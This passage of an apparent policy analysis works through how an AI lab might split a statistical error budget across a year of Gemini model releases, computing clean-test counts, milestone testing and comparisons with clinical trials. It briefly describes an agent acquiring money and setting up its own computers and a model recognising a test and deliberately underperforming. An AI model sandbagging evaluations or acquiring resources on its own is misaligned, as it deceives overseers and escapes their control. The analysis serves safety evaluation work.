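A release with a larger share of the budget faces an easier test. Equal shares favour no release over another, but Google would have had to know in January that there would be 12 releases. A company can end up making fewer or more releases than it planned. 9to5Google reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its June launch while Google tested it with partners, and it had still not appeared in the developer release notes when Argon came out in October. If Google had planned ten releases at 0.5% each, Carbon would have used the last share, and giving Hydrogen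 and Neon 0.5% each as well would have raised the total from 5% to 6%.

Shrinking shares require no forecast, but they strongly favour early releases. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets half the budget, 78 times as much as Neon. The strictness of each test depends only on release order, though a stricter test for later models makes sense if they are more dangerous. Hydrogen, which Google presented as a fast and cheap model for everyday work, faces a stricter test than Carbon only because it came out two weeks later.

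Calendar shares are larger for releases that follow a long gap. Argon came 41 days after 3.8 Flash and gets 0.56%, while Neon came six days after Hydrogen and gets 0.08%. A regulator might like this, because a company that releases models in quick succession has to meet a higher standard each time. The shares also depend on the shape of the function. An O'Brien–Fleming-type function would give 3.1 Pro only 0.000012% and Argon about 1%. In a trial, small early shares protect against acting on data from a handful of patients. They don't serve that purpose here, because every model has its own test data.

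Google Cloud released a cyber version of Neon to approved defenders on 23 November, which adds a thirteenth decision. Its technical name includes the word "permissive", which suggests that it refuses fewer requests than ordinary Neon, so it probably deserves its own test. Equal shares leave nothing for it. Shrinking shares give it 0.027%, and calendar shares give it 0.068%, the five days' worth that has built up since Neon. In both cases the total stays below 5% without any change to earlier decisions.

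### How many clean tests each release needs

To turn a share into a number of tests, suppose a model fails at rate p and the tests are independent. The chance that it gets through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If that chance must be no more than α, then n clean tests rule out any failure rate above about

ln(1/α) ÷ n

For α = 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. The table shows how the number of tests changes with the share of the budget and with the rate the lab wants to rule out.

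| Error allowed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (undivided) | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3.0 million |
| 0.42% (equal shares) | 5,500 | 55,000 | 5.5 million |
| 0.045% (Carbon, shrinking shares) | 7,700 | 77,000 | 7.7 million |
| 0.000012% (3.1 Pro, O'Brien–Fleming type) | 16,000 | 159,000 | 15.9 million |

Ruling out a lower failure rate requires far more extra tests than dividing the budget does. Carbon's share is 1/110 of the whole budget but needs only 2.6 times as many tests, while ruling out a failure rate 100 times lower takes 100 times as many. A lab that could run ten times the original 30,000 tests could use them to rule out a rate of one in 100,000, or it could keep the limit at one in 10,000 and divide its 5% into 512 billion equal shares.

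The choice of schedule therefore matters less than the table of shares suggests. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 for all 12 models, Google would need about 660,000 clean tests in total with equal shares, 690,000 with calendar shares and 780,000 with shrinking shares. If it ignored how errors accumulate across models and tested each one at the 5% level, it would still need about 360,000.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A model that fails once in 100,000 tasks has a tenth of the failure rate the limit allows, but it would pass 77,000 tests without a failure only 46% of the time. Google could instead plan about 141,000 tests and allow up to three failures. The chance of wrongly passing a model at the limit would be the same, but the safer model would pass about 95% of the time.

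Whether a lab can run this many tests depends on how long each answer takes to mark. Google had six days between Hydrogen and Neon. Software can check thousands of answers an hour, but if an expert needed half an hour for each, 77,000 tests would take one person about 19 years of full-time work.

### Testing a dangerous task one step at a time

Some of the worst outcomes require an AI agent to complete a long series of steps, such as acquiring money and then setting up its own computers. Testers can start the agent at each step, or milestone, and see whether it passes. If an agent has a 1% chance of passing each of four milestones, its chance of passing all four in a row is one in 100 million. A lab can therefore learn about a very rare outcome by testing for much more common ones.

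*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* works out what a series of failed attempts proves about a campaign of many attempts. The answer depends on how much progress a failure erases. Let p₁ to p_k be the chances of passing each of k milestones on one attempt, and B the total number of attempts at any milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, then

P(completing the task) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

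because the agent needs an unbroken run of k successes, and such a run can end at only B − k + 1 points. If a failure erases nothing, the successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. The multiplier is then the number of ways to choose k attempts out of B, which is much larger. With 1,000 attempts and four milestones, it rises from 997 to about 41 billion.

Suppose a lab wants to show that an agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of completing four milestones in 1,000 attempts. The paper's method requires the following numbers of tests, divided equally among the milestones, with the agent failing every one:

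| What a failure erases | 5% error allowed | 0.045% error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 168 | 432 |
| Nothing | 13,516 | 34,716 |

Direct testing at the 5% level would take about 30,000 whole campaigns of up to 1,000 attempts each, so testing by milestone takes far less work in both cases. But the number of attempts that the same test results can support depends on whether failures erase progress. In the paper's example, an agent fails ten tests at each of four milestones, and the lab wants 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The results support that limit for 169 attempts if every failure erases all progress, but for only ten if failures erase nothing. An agent that saves its work or leaves notes for its next attempt is closer to the second case.

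The calculation assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. It also assumes that the agent's chance of passing each milestone is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. A hidden shared cause breaks that second assumption. Suppose 1% of campaigns begin with a stolen password that makes every step succeed, and every attempt fails in the rest. At the start of a campaign, the chance of passing any one milestone is 1%, so multiplying gives a chance of one in 10,000 for passing two. The real chance is one in 100, because the same password opens both. Multiplying the failure rates of a nuclear plant's two generators is wrong for the same reason if a single cause can disable both.

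### Reusing tests and trying again

The union bound holds even when tests are dependent, so Google could use one set of questions for all 12 models, as long as nobody used the results to develop later models. In practice, developers learn from failures. Suppose a model responds dangerously to one request in 10,000. A set of 77,000 questions would reveal about eight such requests. If the developers train the model to refuse those eight and run the same set again, they will see no failures. But if the model has learned nothing more general, a fresh set would reveal about eight more.

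Leaked questions do similar damage. Suppose that half of the 77,000 questions are in the training data and that the model handles them all correctly. Only the other 38,500 still provide evidence. A model at the limit then has a 2.1% chance of passing instead of 0.045%, so the leak has multiplied the chance of error by 47. The total for the year would be wrong even though the company had divided its budget correctly.

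Retesting until a model passes also makes the sum invalid. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives the general rule that testers who choose the number of tests or the passing standard after seeing results must recalculate the error rate for the whole procedure. If each repaired model counts as a new attempt, as it does under Zhang and colleagues' protocol, Google's 12 releases might have involved 20 or 30 tests, and nobody outside the company would know how many.

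At this pace, the supply of new questions may be a bigger problem than the error budget. If each of 12 models gets a smaller share of that budget than the last, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 for every model would require about 780,000 new questions a year. A language model could write most of them, but it might miss the same dangers as the model under test. REUSE, the method for fixed benchmarks described earlier, would allow developers to reuse some questions by telling them only whether a model passed, but engineers need to see a failure to fix it.

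### How the calendar compares with a clinical trial

The assumptions behind trial methods fit a year of model releases unevenly.

Trials are meant to last long enough for the relevant harm to appear. Google's 12 releases came an average of 25 days apart. On 8 October, Google stopped offering 3.7 Flash to users of its main developer service, eight weeks after releasing it, so a harm that takes six months to appear could not have shown up while most developers were using that model. Studies of biological risk have the same problem, because people need time to learn laboratory techniques and carry out experiments. If a six-month study of 3.1 Pro had started on the day it came out, Google would have released six more models before the study ended. The study could still show whether 3.1 Pro was dangerous, but it could not show that later models were safe, because they might give better help.

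Waiting for slow studies is also risky. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late may leave society exposed to serious risks. A lab could ease this dilemma by continuing to study a model after withdrawing it, as trial researchers follow patients after treatment ends. The results would come too late for the first decision but could correct the budget for later ones.

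Repeated analyses of a clinical trial share patients, and statisticians can calculate exactly how much that overlap matters, but nobody can do this for successive models. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) notes that 3.8 Flash and its cyber version have the same technical foundation, so a flaw in one is likely to be in the other. The tests may also share flaws. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the card for the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, for its approach to evaluation. Using one approach makes models easier to compare, and it doesn't have to mean using the same questions. But if the approach can't detect a certain danger, 12 passes provide no more reassurance about that danger than one, and the union bound, which still limits errors due to chance, can't correct for this.

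Unlike a drug, which stays the same throughout its trial, a model name like "Gemini 4 Neon" covers many possible systems. Google Cloud offers Neon with four levels of reasoning effort, and customers can let it run code or operate a computer. Testing only the default level would reveal little about the highest one. Google would not have to divide Neon's share among the four levels if it released the model only when all four passed. A mistaken release would then require an unacceptable level to pass its own test, and the chance of that is no more than the full share. This requires four times as many tests, or about 322,000 with shrinking shares. Testing every combination of tools as well would quickly become impractical.

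Customers can also change the system after the test. In November, Google Cloud made fine-tuning generally available for 3.8 Flash, so customers can train the model further on their own data. The system can also change without the customer's involvement. When Google retired 3.7 Flash from its main developer service, it automatically sent requests for that model to 3.8 Flash. A hospital that had tested its software with 3.7 Flash would have been running a different system. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, identify such updates as one reason traditional safety cases don't suit AI. Those cases assume that an approved system stays fixed until the next design change or review, but the owner of an AI application often doesn't control the model inside it.

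Unlike the planned end of a trial, the end of a calendar year is arbitrary. If the error budget started again each January, Google could allow up to 25% over five years. It would also have a reason to hold back models in December. With shrinking shares, the thirteenth model of the year would get 0.027%, but if it were released as the first of the next year, it would get 2.5%, about 90 times as much. Never restarting the count would solve this problem. At 12 releases a year, the sixtieth release, at the end of the fifth year, would get a share of about 0.0014%. It would need 112,000 clean tests to rule out one failure in 10,000, compared with 80,000 for the twelfth release. The lack of an end date is probably the easiest difference from trial practice to deal with.

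Reversibility is much harder to achieve. A trial committee that finds harm can have patients stop taking the drug, and Google can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But it can't recall Gemma 4, whose licence allows people to modify and share it. *Gemma 4* reports that developers had downloaded earlier Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. If Google discovered a serious flaw in Gemma 4, it could publish a corrected version, but the original would remain in circulation.

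None of the three schedules accounts for this. They all gave Gemma 4 about 0.4%, even though it was the only one of the 12 models that Google could not withdraw. Under the schedule with shrinking shares, it had an easier test than any of the nine later models. A lab should give an open model a smaller share than a hosted model with the same abilities. It should also test versions that outsiders have fine-tuned to remove the safeguards, since those versions will exist soon after release.

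### Larger decisions, made less often

One way to handle the fast pace of releases is to make fewer decisions. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind already approves model releases, and it could also keep the count. If the forum met once a quarter and approved or rejected all of that quarter's models together, it would make four decisions a year, with 1.25% for each. As with Neon's reasoning levels, every model in a group could use the full 1.25%, provided that the forum released them only if all of them passed. The 12 models would then need about 530,000 clean tests instead of 660,000.

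That saving is modest, and a single bad model would hold up the others in its group. The larger benefit is that each quarter's group would be in use for three months before the next decision, which would also give testers time to write new questions. But each step up in capability would be bigger, so a mistake could do more harm before anyone noticed.

Delay can also help attackers. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives hospitals, governments and telecommunications companies early access so that they can find and repair weaknesses before new threats arrive. With quarterly decisions, the forum could still let approved defenders use a model while it waits for evidence. But vetted defenders are unlikely to misuse a model, so their experience would reveal faults and accidents more readily than criminal uses. Carbon's 13 days of restricted access probably helped security but could provide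 little evidence about what would happen after general release.

### Counting capability instead of days

When progress speeds up, reviews scheduled by date each have to cover more change. If models improve twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a quarterly review has to cover twice the gain. A lab could avoid this by holding a full review after each fixed rise in capability. For example, it could rate its models on a 100-point scale and allow at most ten points of improvement between reviews. If progress doubled in speed, the reviews would come twice as often.

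The lab should not simply divide the error budget in proportion to capability gained, as a trial divides it in proportion to information. A model with a large gain would then get a large share and therefore an easier test, when it should face a harder one. Scaling by capability suits a harm budget better, because a more capable model uses up more of the limit, and one large jump leaves the lab less room for others.

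Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines capability levels for several dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Reaching one of these levels is an obvious reason for a full review. But with only a few widely spaced levels, a lab could make many smaller improvements without a full review, so the lab would also need finer steps between them.

Measuring those steps is difficult. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them in advance, and that new tools or fine-tuning can change the risks. A model that scores 60 at release might reach 70 when someone connects it to better software. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility. A low score also doesn't prove that a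 model is safe. A small model like Hydrogen might never trigger a capability review but could still inherit a flaw from the way Google trains its larger models, so every release would need some tests of its own.

### Approvals that run out

Automatic expiry, a feature of deVadoss's certificates, deals with changes after release. For example, a model might go out of service after 90 days unless the lab had renewed its approval. To renew it, the lab has to argue for keeping the model in light of anything learned since release, whereas without expiry someone has to notice a problem and argue for withdrawal.

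Each renewal has to use part of the error budget. If the model has not changed, the lab can add new test results to the old ones. Successive renewals are then like interim analyses in a clinical trial, and an error-spending function can set the standard for each. If the model has changed, the lab has to start again with new tests. Google's habit of replacing models after a few months would make many renewals unnecessary, but an application should switch to a successor only after someone has tested the application with the new model.

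Expiry can't work for open weights, because people could keep using their copies after a licence ran out. A lab could instead host the model on its own computers first and publish the weights only after a set period, such as six months, without serious problems. Hosted use would not reveal everything that outsiders might do with a modified copy, but the delay would give slow studies time to finish while the lab could still decide not to publish the weights.
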